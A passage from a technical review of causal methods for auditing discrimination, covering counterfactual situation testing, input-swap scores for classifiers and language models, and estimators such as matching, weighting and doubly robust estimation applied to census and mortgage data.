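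The disturbances stay fixed here, and finding them requires the model's equations as well as its graph. Records alone leave the same kind of uncertainty as before. In the first set of figures for the toy university, 75% of the women and 25% of the men applied to CS. For a woman who chose CS, the same bounds used for the rejected applicant put the probability that she would have chosen EE as a man between (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 = 67% and 100%. A fully specified model gives a single figure, but only because its author has made assumptions about the disturbances that can't be checked against the records. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth for the model, and treat it as a way for experts and the people affected to agree on a view of the problem.

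Their own method, counterfactual situation testing, combines the two kinds of comparison. It takes the k women most similar to the complainant and the k men most similar to her male counterpart, then subtracts the men's rejection rate from the women's. For example, a low-scoring woman in the first set of figures might have applied to CS when her male counterpart would have applied to EE. Ordinary situation testing compares her with low-scoring men in CS and finds no difference. Counterfactual situation testing compares the 80% rejection rate of low-scoring women in CS with the 60% rate of low-scoring men in EE and finds a gap of 20 percentage points.

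Alvarez and Ruggieri defend this comparison by arguing that if a woman has to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, comparing her with men who earn the same unfairly ignores her extra effort. That is a reason to look beyond direct discrimination, and they designed the method for indirect discrimination under European Union law. A bank could reply that it needs to know whether borrowers can repay, regardless of how hard they worked for their salaries. The method doesn't hold salary or any other attribute fixed as a legitimate reason for a decision, so it can flag cases that the law would excuse. Alvarez and Ruggieri call its findings "potential" discrimination, to be argued over in court.

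Using groups of neighbours also allows them to calculate a confidence interval. If p_c is the women's rejection rate and p_t the men's, its lower limit is

p_c − p_t − z · √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

with z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the bank rejected 12 of 15 women and 6 of 15 men, the gap would be 40 points and the lower limit about 13, so the gap would be statistically significant with τ = 0. If it rejected 9 of the men, the lower limit would be about −7 points, and the gap would not be significant. The interval covers only the uncertainty about the two rejection rates. If the causal model is wrong, the method may be looking at the wrong men, and a narrow interval gives no warning of that.

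The method and counterfactual fairness can disagree about the same person. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), sketches a proof. A classifier might reject both the woman and her counterpart, which is counterfactually fair. But if the counterpart is just below the cutoff, the classifier may accept most of the men similar to him while rejecting all the women similar to her. The classifier can also make different decisions for the woman and her counterpart but reject her neighbours and his at similar rates. The first kind of disagreement seems a good reason to look at the neighbours, since one borderline case is weak evidence of fairness.

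The 2025 version also covers people with more than one protected attribute. A non-white woman may suffer discrimination as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person, which Alvarez and Ruggieri call multiple discrimination, or specifically as a non-white woman, which they call intersectional discrimination. In their experiments, testing for multiple discrimination failed to capture intersectional discrimination, although the law recognizes only multiple discrimination.

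## Scoring a classifier instead of past decisions

When a committee rejects a woman, an auditor has to infer from other applicants how it would have treated her as a man. If a program made the decision, the auditor can change the sex on her application and run the program again.

### Running the program twice

A classifier is a function f of the protected attribute A and the other inputs X, and its output is Ŷ = f(A, X). In a causal graph, f is the equation for Ŷ, and the inputs are its only parents. Choosing the value of every input is therefore an intervention on all the parents at once, and the discrimination score at x is simply

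f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Scoring a classifier requires no adjustment set, and hidden common causes can't bias the score, because the auditor sets the inputs instead of observing them. If the program outputs only yes or no, the auditor can identify exactly which rejected women would have been accepted as men. If it outputs a probability, the score is the difference between two probabilities.

This score measures discrimination in a classifier's predictions, Ŷ, rather than in the past decisions or outcomes, Y, that companies usually train the classifier on. Ŷ and Y can have different causes. A classifier trained on a committee's decisions may copy the committee's bias against women, drop it, or rely on information the committee never saw.

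### The share of inputs that flip

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) turns this test into a single number for a whole program. Its "causal discrimination score" is the share of possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the output. This score ignores the direction of the change, so despite its name it is not an average of the discrimination scores defined earlier. If the program accepts a share u of inputs only with A=1 and a share v only with A=0, the average discrimination score over all inputs is u − v, whereas the causal discrimination score is u + v.

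In one of their examples, a lender approves a random 30% of "purple" applicants and the 30% of "green" applicants with the most savings. Both groups have the same approval rate. If the random choice has nothing to do with savings, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of applicants would get a loan only if they were purple, and another 21% only if they were green. The average score is zero, but Galhotra's score is 42%.

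Trying every possible input would take too long, so their testing tool, Themis, draws inputs at random, giving every combination of values the same chance. For each input it tries the attribute's other values and records whether the output changes. If a share p of the first r inputs has flipped, the margin of error is

z · √[p(1 − p) / r]

where z depends on the confidence level. Themis stops when the margin falls below a limit that the user chooses. For 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, it needs about 240 inputs if 10% of them flip.

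Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers that predict income or credit risk, 12 of which use methods meant to prevent discrimination. One decision tree, designed to be fair to both sexes, had success rates for men and women that differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing the sex flipped its prediction for 11.27% of inputs, and changing the race flipped it for 38.40%. Smaller differences in their results may be noise, because they report a gap in success rates of 8.90 points for one classifier but a flip rate of 7.20%. Over all possible inputs, the gap can't exceed the flip rate.

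The score can also rise just because an attribute has more values. An input counts if any alternative value changes the output, so an attribute such as country gives the program many chances to flip. Testing several attributes together can only raise the score further. For one classifier, changing race, country or both flipped 98.1% of inputs. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to methods for removing discrimination, but it belongs to a standard classifier that made no such attempt.)

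### Which inputs to test

Uniform sampling gives rare combinations of attributes the same weight as common ones. Suppose a lender's program would change its decision for every clerk if the applicant's sex were switched, but not for anyone else. If clerk is one of ten possible occupations, the score is 10%, even if 40% of real applicants are clerks.

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, compared Themis with tests on real records. For 37 of 72 classifiers, changing the protected attribute flipped the output for at least one training record. Themis found flips in only 22 of the 72, so it missed at least 15 of the 37, which Yu attributes to uniform sampling.

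The stopping rule may be an equally important cause. If the decision flips for none of the first inputs, p is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero and Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample. If a program's decision flips for one input in 200, a minimum of 100 inputs would lead Themis to score it zero about 61% of the time. One score in the thesis is 0.009709, or 1/103, which suggests that this test stopped after 103 inputs, although the thesis describes samples of 50,000.

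Galhotra and colleagues prefer to test all possible inputs because a sample of real ones can hide a discriminatory rule. The controlled direct effect has the same advantage over the natural direct effect. They call the score for a chosen population "apparent" discrimination, but that score is the right one for counting how many actual applicants a program treats differently.

They also concede that changing only one characteristic can create unrealistic inputs. The Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, has a family relationship field whose values include "husband" and "wife". Changing only a husband's sex produces a kind of record the program was probably never trained on, so its output may be poor evidence of how it treats women.

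### Programs that never see the attribute

If f doesn't take race as an input, f(1, x) and f(0, x) are the same calculation, so every score is zero. A bank could therefore pass the test by deleting the race column, even if its program rejected everyone from certain zip codes.

One of Yu's classifiers, which predicts income from the Adult data, shows how this can happen with sex. Its true-positive and false-positive rates differed between men and women by about 12 percentage points on average, but Themis gave it a score of zero. Sex had little influence on its predictions, while being a "husband" had a large influence. Early stopping may also have contributed to the zero. When Yu hid the distinction between husbands and wives and retrained the classifier, the average difference fell to about 6 points, with no loss of accuracy.

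An auditor can look for such proxies by estimating how the attribute affects the output through the other inputs. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, by Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, compares the attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its total effect on a program's predictions. The comparison is meant to help courts decide whether a discriminatory outcome would have occurred without the program.

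They simulated a company whose past decisions favoured liberals over conservatives by 2.7 percentage points overall. They then trained four classifiers, none of which had political affiliation as an input, so an input swap would give all four a score of zero. The total effects were very different:

| Classifier | Effect of being liberal on hiring |
|---|---|
| Closely matches past decisions | +2.7 points |
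| Relies mainly on where applicants live | −8.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −21.9 points |
| Emphasizes community service | +8.1 points |

The second classifier reverses the direction of the original effect, and the last one triples its size. Whether that is unfair depends on whether community service is a legitimate reason to hire someone. Measuring these effects also brings back the problems that the input swap avoids. The auditor needs a causal graph and data on the applicants, because access to the program alone doesn't show how political affiliation affects where they live.

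### The suburb in the salary model

Xu and colleagues propose another way to deal with inputs that aren't causes of the real outcome. Their audit agency can run a company's classifier but has no access to its training data. It could simply change the race in each test case and see whether the prediction changes, which they call the naive situation test. They argue that this test can miss discrimination, and give six predictions for people with the same high level of education. The two suburbs are called North and South here:

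| Race | People in North (predicted salary above $50,000) | People in South (predicted salary $50,000 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 1 |
| Black | 1 | 2 |

The naive test finds no discrimination because the prediction depends only on the suburb. Xu and colleagues call the suburb irrelevant to salary and conclude that the classifier discriminates, because it predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white people and only one third of the black people.

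Their Unbiased Situation Test averages over the suburb. It divides the inputs other than race into b, the causes of the real salary, and c, everything else. It then calculates

P(Ŷ=1 | a, b) = Σ_c P(Ŷ=1 | a, b, c) · P(c)

for each race and takes the difference. The classifier supplies the first factor, and the agency can get P(c) from a source such as a census.

They tried this on 46,447 people from the Adult data, with education, marital status, type of employer and working hours as the causes of salary. They also assigned each person to one of two simulated suburbs, with high-earning white people in the first and everyone else in the second. The actual assignment must have been partly random, because 36.9% of people live in the first suburb but only 24.1% have high salaries. Adding the suburb as an input raised the classifiers' accuracy from about 81% to 90%.

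The agency tested a random 1% of the records, ten times over. Recall is the share of discriminated people that a test finds, and precision is the share of the people it flags who really were discriminated against:

| Classifier | Recall, naive | Recall, unbiased | Precision, naive | Precision, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
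| Random forest | 57.7% | 65.2% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

The unbiased test did better every time. When the agency's cases contained too many or too few people who had been discriminated against, it also beat an audit that left out the suburb and estimated discrimination directly from those cases. For the support vector machine, that audit had a recall of 36% to 40%, compared with about 90% for the unbiased test.

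But the unbiased test fails on the six-person example meant to show why it is necessary. Three people live in each suburb, so P(c) is one half for both suburbs. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50% for both white and black people, and the score is zero, as in the naive test. To get the gap of one third, the formula would have to weight the suburbs by P(c | a), the share of each race living in each suburb. In general, the correct weight is P(c | a, b), which equals P(c) only if the suburb is unrelated to race and education, and here it is related to race.

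The same thing happens with any classifier that ignores race. It makes the same prediction for both races in each suburb, so their averages weighted by P(c) are also the same. The classifiers in the experiment did use race, so the test could find differences.

The underlying problem is that the real salary and the predicted salary have different graphs. In the real world, the suburb is a collider between race and salary, which is why holding it fixed can mislead:

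race → salary → suburb ← race

In the program, however, the suburb is an input:

race → suburb → predicted salary

The prediction can't affect where someone already lives, so the suburb is now a mediator between race and the prediction. The naive test holds the suburb fixed, as a direct effect requires, so it is right that this classifier doesn't discriminate directly. The gap of one third is indirect, but it may still be unlawful, since using a suburb in this way resembles redlining. If a program doesn't take race as an input, Xu and colleagues would treat a proxy such as the suburb as the protected attribute. Here, changing the suburb flips the prediction for all six people.

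The precision and recall figures also mix up the two graphs. Xu and colleagues used people's actual salaries, not the classifier, to determine who had "really" suffered discrimination. If the test finds no discrimination against such a person, the test may have missed it, or the classifier may treat that person fairly. Xu and colleagues use the first interpretation when they calculate recall, which the missed cases lower to 65.2% for the random forest. They use the second when they rank the classifiers by fairness. There they count such cases as discrimination that the classifier corrected, and the random forest comes first with a correction rate of 35.2%. The precision and recall figures therefore show how well the test finds discrimination in real salaries, not how well it audits the classifier.

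### Changing a name in a prompt

To test a language model for discrimination, the auditor changes words in a text. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic varied a person's age, sex and race across 70 kinds of decisions. Their "discrimination score" compared the log-odds of a favourable answer for each person with those for a baseline person. They found that the model favoured women and minorities.

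Newer audits mostly change names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictional job applications each. The two applicants in a pair had the same sex, education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model decided whether to offer each a phone interview. The results for five of the models show how much the choice of score matters:

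| Model | Interview only with White name | Interview only with Black name | White rate minus Black rate | Share of pairs that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

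The last column is Galhotra's score for these applications. GPT-oss-120b changes its decision five times as often as Gemma-4-31B, but its changes almost cancel out, and only Gemma's gap is statistically significant. Some of the changes might not be effects of race, because replacing one White name with another might also change decisions, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The gap between the two rates is better evidence of a preference for one race, although it can hide preferences that cancel out.

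GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, and seven of those results were significant after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation has only one model.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each domain had 12 applications, which they combined with 40 names. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any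 effect of race or sex they measured.

Small effects could still exist. In lending, the ranking test couldn't reliably detect a difference below 0.13 places, which is twice the largest effect in the earlier research it was meant to check. Also, when four candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equally and usually described the request as a test for bias. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks can't be used to measure the effect of race.

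Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised some of the tests by giving the candidates different qualifications, balanced across the races. But swapping inputs avoids confounding only if every group gets the same applications. In one smaller test, the Black names happened to come with weaker applications, which produced an apparent gap of 0.32 points. Comparing the same applications across races reduced the gap to 0.01.

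### What else a name changes

A name can also suggest social class or how foreign someone is. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the applications that Vohra and Ravikiran used, warns that Hispanic names in particular don't isolate race. This kind of audit measures the effect of the name, and a later section discusses whether a name can stand for race.

Some audits change even more. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering both sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, each in two roles, to estimate the applicant's salary. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in more than the name, title and pronouns. A female version might say "understanding" and "people manager" where the male version of the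 same résumé said "technical" and "technical lead".

To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same descriptions in a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one acting as a senior expert. Where detectable, this effect accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate for every model in both roles. Without this experiment, an auditor might have attributed the whole gap to sex, though much of it came from how the applicant's work was described.

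Changing only the name can also miss some discrimination. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), earlier research found that the wording of a résumé can reveal someone's identity even without identifying details. A model could respond to that wording whatever the name is.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) set out to measure such indirect effects. They used American population statistics to build 60,800 résumés in which qualifications, names and addresses vary with race and sex roughly as they do in the population. They separate the effect through qualifications from the effect through names and addresses. Their graph treats a name as a mediator, so the effect of race through a name on the model's score is indirect, although most name-swap audits treat it as direct.

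It also matters where in the hiring process the auditor changes the name. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models wrote nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The name changed how the summaries framed the candidates, which affected later hiring judgments. If a company uses one model to summarize résumés and another to choose candidates, an auditor who changes the name only at the second stage leaves the summary fixed. The audit can then miss the effect of any bias in the summary, just as it can when a biased interview score is held fixed.

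*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gives language models real American mortgage applications that never mention race. As a proxy for race, it varies whether the neighbourhood is mostly White or mostly minority, rather than varying a name. It also examines the models' reasons for rejecting an application, because these determine what the applicant has to fix before trying again. An effect of the neighbourhood would be a direct effect of that input but an indirect effect of the applicant's race, which the models are never given.

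## Estimating the score from records

Once the analyst has chosen the variables X to hold fixed, the discrimination score at x is the difference between the two groups' success rates when X = x. Records give only estimates of these rates, and for some values of x they give no estimate at all.

### Overlap

A stratum that contains no men has no score, because it has no records of how the decision-maker treats men of that kind. Collecting more records will fix this if the men are missing by chance, but not if the stratum excludes them by definition, as the "husband" category in the Adult dataset excludes women.

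An analyst can check for overlap by counting the women and men in each stratum. With many variables, it is easier to look at the propensity score e(x), the probability of being a woman given x. A value near 0 or 1 means that nearly everyone with those characteristics is of one sex. Qureshi and colleagues warn that putting too many variables into the propensity model can produce such values. In their analysis of Adult, they dropped the relationship field because they considered it a proxy for sex. Dropping it improves overlap but would bias the score if relationship were a parent of the decision.

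The overlap an analyst needs depends on which average they want to estimate. Averaging the score over the women's characteristics requires men in every stratum that contains women, but strata with only men don't affect this average. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly limited overlap assumption to estimate how much of a health disparity would remain if both groups received the same treatment.

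If one sex is missing from a person's neighbourhood, Qureshi and colleagues substitute a rate from the whole dataset. For a missing male rejection rate, they specify the overall share of favourable decisions, which is presumably a slip. Substitution always produces a score, but one of the two rates compared no longer describes people similar to that person. Leaving such cases out of the average is more honest, as long as the analyst reports which people the average still covers.

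### Stratification and regression

Stratification is the simplest estimator. If a stratum has n₁ men and n₀ women, with observed success rates p₁ and p₀, then

score = p₁ − p₀

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

Stratification assumes nothing about how X affects the decision, but it requires enough people of each sex in every stratum. In the toy university's second set of figures, the score for low-scoring computer science applicants was 6 points, estimated from 450 women and 150 men. Its standard error is 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15.

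The university's file contains every applicant, so the six-point gap describes exactly what happened to them. But the score is meant to measure how the university treats applicants like these, and the gap also reflects chance differences between these particular men and women, such as who wrote a good essay.

Outcome regression fits a model μ(a, x) of the success rate and estimates the score as

μ̂(1, x) − μ̂(0, x)

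A regression model uses data from similar strata, so it can give precise estimates even for small ones, but it fails if the form of the model is wrong. For example, the hiring company from an earlier section hires 20% of poorly qualified applicants of either sex, but 50% of highly qualified women and 70% of highly qualified men. A linear regression with no interaction between sex and qualification gives all men an advantage of 10 percentage points, when the true scores are 0 for poorly qualified men and 20 for highly qualified men. A regression also produces scores for strata without any women by extrapolating from other strata, and its output may not show this.

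The coefficient of a logistic regression measures a ratio of odds, so it is not a score. If women's odds of success are 0.34 times men's, the score is about 25 points when half the men succeed, but only 3 points when 5% of them do.

### Matching and weighting

Matching finds a man j(i) with similar characteristics for each woman i, and averages the differences in outcome over the n₀ women:

(1/n₀) · Σ over women (y_j(i) − y_i)

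Matching assumes that matched people don't differ in anything else that affects the decision. The more variables there are, the harder it is to find good matches. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried to match women and men in the Adult data on 45 features. Among 46,033 people, exact matching found no pairs. Nearest-neighbour matching found partners for 13,330 women but used only 4,922 different men, so each of these men was matched to 2.7 women on average.

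The weights w = e(x)/(1 − e(x)), used earlier for the men in a woman's neighbourhood, can also make all the men in a dataset resemble the women as a group. The estimate is then

(Σ over men w·y) / (Σ over men w) − success rate of the women

At the hiring company, 60% of the women and 40% of the men are poorly qualified. To match the women's mix of qualifications, poorly qualified men get a weight of 1.5 (60/40) and highly qualified men a weight of 2/3 (40/60). The weighted hiring rate for men is 40%, and subtracting the women's 32% gives 8 points, the correct average over the women.

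Weighting requires a correct propensity model, and it becomes unstable when overlap is poor. In a stratum with 99 women and one man, the man gets a weight of 99. If 100 men in other strata have a weight of 1 each, the 101 men together provide about as much information as four equally weighted men.

Khademi and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They estimated women's odds of a high income at 0.34 times men's using weighting and 0.56 times using one form of matching. The first figure averages over everyone and the second only over women, so they need not agree. But the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.17 to 0.70, which is very wide for 46,000 records and suggests that a few people have enormous weights.

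Jackson and colleagues recommend checking the weights before looking at any results. The mean weight should be close to its expected value, and the weighted group should have the same distribution of characteristics as the group it is meant to resemble.

Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, describe an average that avoids both extrapolation and extreme weights. They study methods that economists use to split a wage gap into a part explained by characteristics and an unexplained part. In a version based on work by Neumark in 1988, the analyst compares each person with the average for both sexes at the same characteristics. If the adjustment set is right, the unexplained part is then

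Σ_x P(x) · e(x)(1 − e(x)) · score(x) / [P(A=0) · P(A=1)]

Strata with only one sex get no weight, and the formula never divides by a small propensity score. But the weights add up to less than one whenever characteristics help predict sex. At the hiring company they add up to 0.96, so a uniform 20-point advantage for men would appear as 19.2 points. Flachaire and Picard warn against including variables that predict group membership but are irrelevant to the outcome, because each one makes discrimination look smaller.

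### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimator uses both a regression and propensity scores, and is right in large samples if either model is right. For the average over women it is

(1/n₀) · { Σ over women [μ̂(1, x) − y] + Σ over men w · [y − μ̂(1, x)] }

The first sum compares the women's actual outcomes with what the regression predicts for similar men. The second corrects this comparison using the regression's errors for the men, with the men weighted to resemble the women.

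At the hiring company, the regression without an interaction predicts hiring rates of 26% for poorly qualified men and 66% for highly qualified men. The first part of the formula gives an estimate of 10 points. The actual rates are 20% and 70%, so the errors (actual minus predicted) are −6 and +4 points. Weighted by the women's mix of qualifications, the average error is 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 4 = −2 points, which lowers the estimate to 8 points. If the regression were right and the propensity scores wrong, the errors would average zero in each stratum, and the wrong weights would not bias the estimate.

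Double machine learning extends this idea to flexible models such as random forests, which can fit the noise in the records used to train them. *Causal Fairness Analysis* sets out the procedure:

1. Split the records into several parts.
2. For each part, fit both models on all the other parts.
3. Use these models to calculate the terms of the formula for the part left out.
4. Average the terms over all records.

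The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it can be small even if each model is only moderately accurate. Flachaire and Picard show that the right formula depends on which average is being estimated. Neumark's version requires a single regression that pools both sexes, while the others they examine require a separate regression for each sex. No version corrects for a missing variable or shows how a company treats people who never applied.

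### The cost of fine strata

The parents of the decision define the finest strata an auditor needs, but there can be many such strata. Zhang and colleagues tested for an effect of sex on income in 65,123 Adult records. Their graph had nine other parents of income, each reduced to two values, which makes 512 possible strata, of which 376 contained at least one person. The scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.67, with a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.129. Women were disadvantaged by more than five points in 90 strata, and men in 49. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the data contain discrimination.

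Much of the reported spread in scores could be noise. In a stratum with 20 women and 20 men, of whom 25% have high incomes, the standard error of the score is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/20) = 0.137. If every stratum were that small, noise alone would produce the reported spread and put about 72% of the scores beyond the five-point threshold.

The average stratum is larger, with 173 people. If each stratum had 87 women and 87 men, the standard error would be 6.6 points. Noise of that size would account for only a quarter of the reported variance, but it would still push about 168 of the 376 scores past the threshold, more than the 139 that Zhang and colleagues found. Scores are noisier in strata where one sex is scarce. With 17 women and 156 men, the standard error is 11 points. One would need the counts for each stratum to tell how much of the spread is real.

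The signs of the scores are less informative than they look, because noise in small groups of low earners can favour one sex more often than the other. If 10% of both sexes have high incomes and a stratum has only five women, there is a 59% chance that none of them has a high income. In that case the score will usually be positive, even though the true rates are equal.

Testing each of the 376 strata separately at the 5% level would also produce about 19 significant results by chance, even if every true score were zero. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A stratum with 20 women and 20 men would then need a gap of about 52 percentage points to count as significant, so the corrected tests would miss almost all real discrimination in small strata.

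### Pooling and shrinkage

Combining strata reduces noise. None of the toy university's four scores (+6, −10, +5 and −10 points) differs significantly from zero on its own. Pooling the two majors gives +5.4 points (margin of error 5.9) for applicants with low test scores and −10 points (margin of error 7.9) for those with high test scores. The second result is fairly strong evidence of a preference for high-scoring women. Pooling the test-score groups within each major would have hidden this preference, as an earlier section showed. Analysts should therefore choose the groups before seeing the discrimination scores, to avoid the temptation to pick the grouping with the most striking result.

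Shrinkage is a compromise between treating each stratum separately and pooling them all. It moves each score towards the overall average, and moves the noisiest scores furthest:

shrunken score = average + [T²/(T² + SE²)] · (score − average)

SE is the standard error of the score, and T is the standard deviation of the true scores, which the analyst has to estimate. If T is 10 points and the average is zero, a score of 30 points shrinks to about 10 in a stratum with 20 people of each sex, but only to 25 in one with 200 of each. Shrunken scores are more accurate on average, but if a company discriminates in just one small stratum, shrinkage makes that discrimination look like noise.

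Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to allow for small samples. Instead of requiring every score to be below the threshold τ, they require that a share α of them be below it. They guarantee this with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. If μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation,

share of scores between −τ and τ ≥ 1 − (σ² + μ²)/τ²

For Adult, the inequality guarantees that at least 26% of scores are within 15 points of zero. The actual share could be higher, so this bound doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' inference that the share is small. At the five-point threshold, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, although 237 of the 376 strata (63%) are within five points of zero.

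The criterion is also very hard to pass with the small samples it is meant for, because sampling noise adds to σ. Certifying that 90% of scores are within five points requires a σ of at most about 1.6 points. At a rate of 25%, this would take about 1,500 women and 1,500 men in every stratum, even if nobody discriminated.

### The Dutch census

Zhang and colleagues' other dataset doesn't have this problem. It contains 60,421 people from the 2001 Dutch census, and the outcome is whether someone has a high-income occupation. In their graph, the outcome's only parents besides sex are age and level of education, which give 12 strata with about 5,000 people each. All 12 scores are to women's disadvantage, ranging from 0.062 to 0.435 with a mean of 0.222.

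In a stratum with 2,500 people of each sex, the standard error is at most 1.4 points, so noise can't explain a mean of 22 points or the consistent direction. It is less certain that the scores measure a direct effect, because an algorithm inferred the graph from the data, and factors the census doesn't record, such as field of study, could account for part of the gap. A person's occupation also results from many people's decisions, so these scores are not evidence against any particular employer.

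### What software reports

Several software packages calculate direct effects. The R package faircause, which accompanies *Causal Fairness Analysis*, uses double machine learning. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes a Python library from Amazon that calculates conditional probabilities from the records or estimates them with a mixture of normal distributions. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, which calculates the effects from a table of probabilities and uses a language model to write up the results.

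All three take the roles of the variables from the user, and this choice can matter far more than the estimator. These are direct effects of sex on high income in versions of the Adult data, with positive numbers meaning that women are at a disadvantage:

| Analysis | Other variables | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mahajan | Education, occupation, country | 16.5 points |
| Berarducci and colleagues, first example | Education, hours worked | about 16 points |
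| Berarducci and colleagues, second example | Relationship, country, hours worked, occupation | −0.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine variables with two values each | 0.4 points |

Mahajan's figure concerns the predictions of a classifier, while the others concern recorded incomes.

Software can hide poor overlap. FairMind, for example, uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary person to every cell of the table. If a stratum has 20 women and two men, none with a high income, the smoothed rates are 1/22 for women and 1/4 for men. The score is then 20 points, although the records show no difference. If the stratum has no men, smoothing sets the men's rate to 50%.

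### A study of New York mortgages

*Decomposing Discrimination* applies several of these methods to 89,465 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 points. The study estimates a total effect of race of 7.9 points and splits it in two:

| Effect of race on denial | Estimate | 95% interval | Share |
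|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 | 23% |
| Through financial variables | 6.1 points | 4.1 to 8.0 | 77% |

Both are interventional effects, the kind described earlier that draws mediators at random. For the direct effect, the financial profiles come from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, and the comparison is between the denial rates if all applicants were Black and if all were white. With m for the financial profile and w for the neighbourhood's income level and minority share, the formula is

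Σ_w P(w) · Σ_m [P(denied | Black, m, w) − P(denied | white, m, w)] · P(m | white, w)

To calculate the indirect effect, the study treats everyone as Black and replaces the white applicants' profiles with those of Black applicants. It attributes 2.4 of the effect's 6.1 points to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the property. The study divided the total in proportion to regression coefficients rather than estimating the four effects separately.

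The estimator is doubly robust and uses logistic regressions with five-fold cross-fitting. The study used a sample of only 30,000 applications, although the reported run time was less than a minute on a laptop. Using all the records would have made the intervals about 40% narrower, which would have been useful because the lower limit for the direct effect is 0.1.

The printed formula also has its signs reversed. It subtracts the weighted prediction errors for Black applicants and adds those for white applicants, whereas the standard formula in *Causal Fairness Analysis* does the opposite. At the hiring company, the reversed signs would have raised the estimate from 10 points to 12 instead of lowering it to 8. If the study's software follows the printed formula, the method isn't doubly robust.

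### Whether 1.9 points is a lower bound

The study calls its estimate of the direct effect a "conservative lower bound on direct discrimination". The public data can't support this claim, mainly because they don't include credit scores. The study fills in the missing scores from the interest rate if the lender approved the loan, and from the stated reason for denial if it didn't. The interest rate and the denial reason are both consequences of the decision, so an adjustment set must not contain them.

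The resulting bias could make the estimated direct effect too small or too large. If lenders charge Black borrowers higher rates than white borrowers with the same credit, the method assigns Black borrowers credit scores that are too low, and some discrimination then looks like a difference in creditworthiness. But if the substitute measures credit poorly, part of a real difference in creditworthiness remains in the direct effect. Suppose that, among applicants with otherwise identical records, Black applicants are 10 percentage points more likely to have poor credit, and poor credit raises the denial rate by 19 points. That would account for the entire 1.9 points. According to the study, errors in the credit variable probably make the indirect effect too small. For a given total effect, the estimated direct effect would then be too large, so it could not serve as a lower bound.

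Other causes of denial may be missing too. The study's graph includes inherited wealth as an unmeasured cause of both applicants' finances and the lender's decision. The study argues that interventional effects can be estimated despite such hidden causes if race is unrelated to them within neighbourhoods. The management track example in an earlier section is a counterexample. Sex was unrelated to talent in that example, yet adjusting for the track produced a score of −50 points when the true score was zero. *Causal Fairness Analysis* likewise finds that direct effects are not identifiable when a hidden factor affects both the mediators and the decision, unless a more detailed graph provides another way to estimate them.

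The variables listed don't include the individual lender either. If Black applicants more often apply to strict lenders, a direct effect could appear even though every lender treats the two groups alike.

The claim of a lower bound also rests on a proof that the interventional direct effect can't exceed the natural one if more debt never helps an applicant. A simple example contradicts this:

- Half of all applicants would have high debt if they were white. They all have a guarantor, and lenders never deny them.
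- The other half would have low debt if they were white. Lenders deny them only if they are Black and have high debt.

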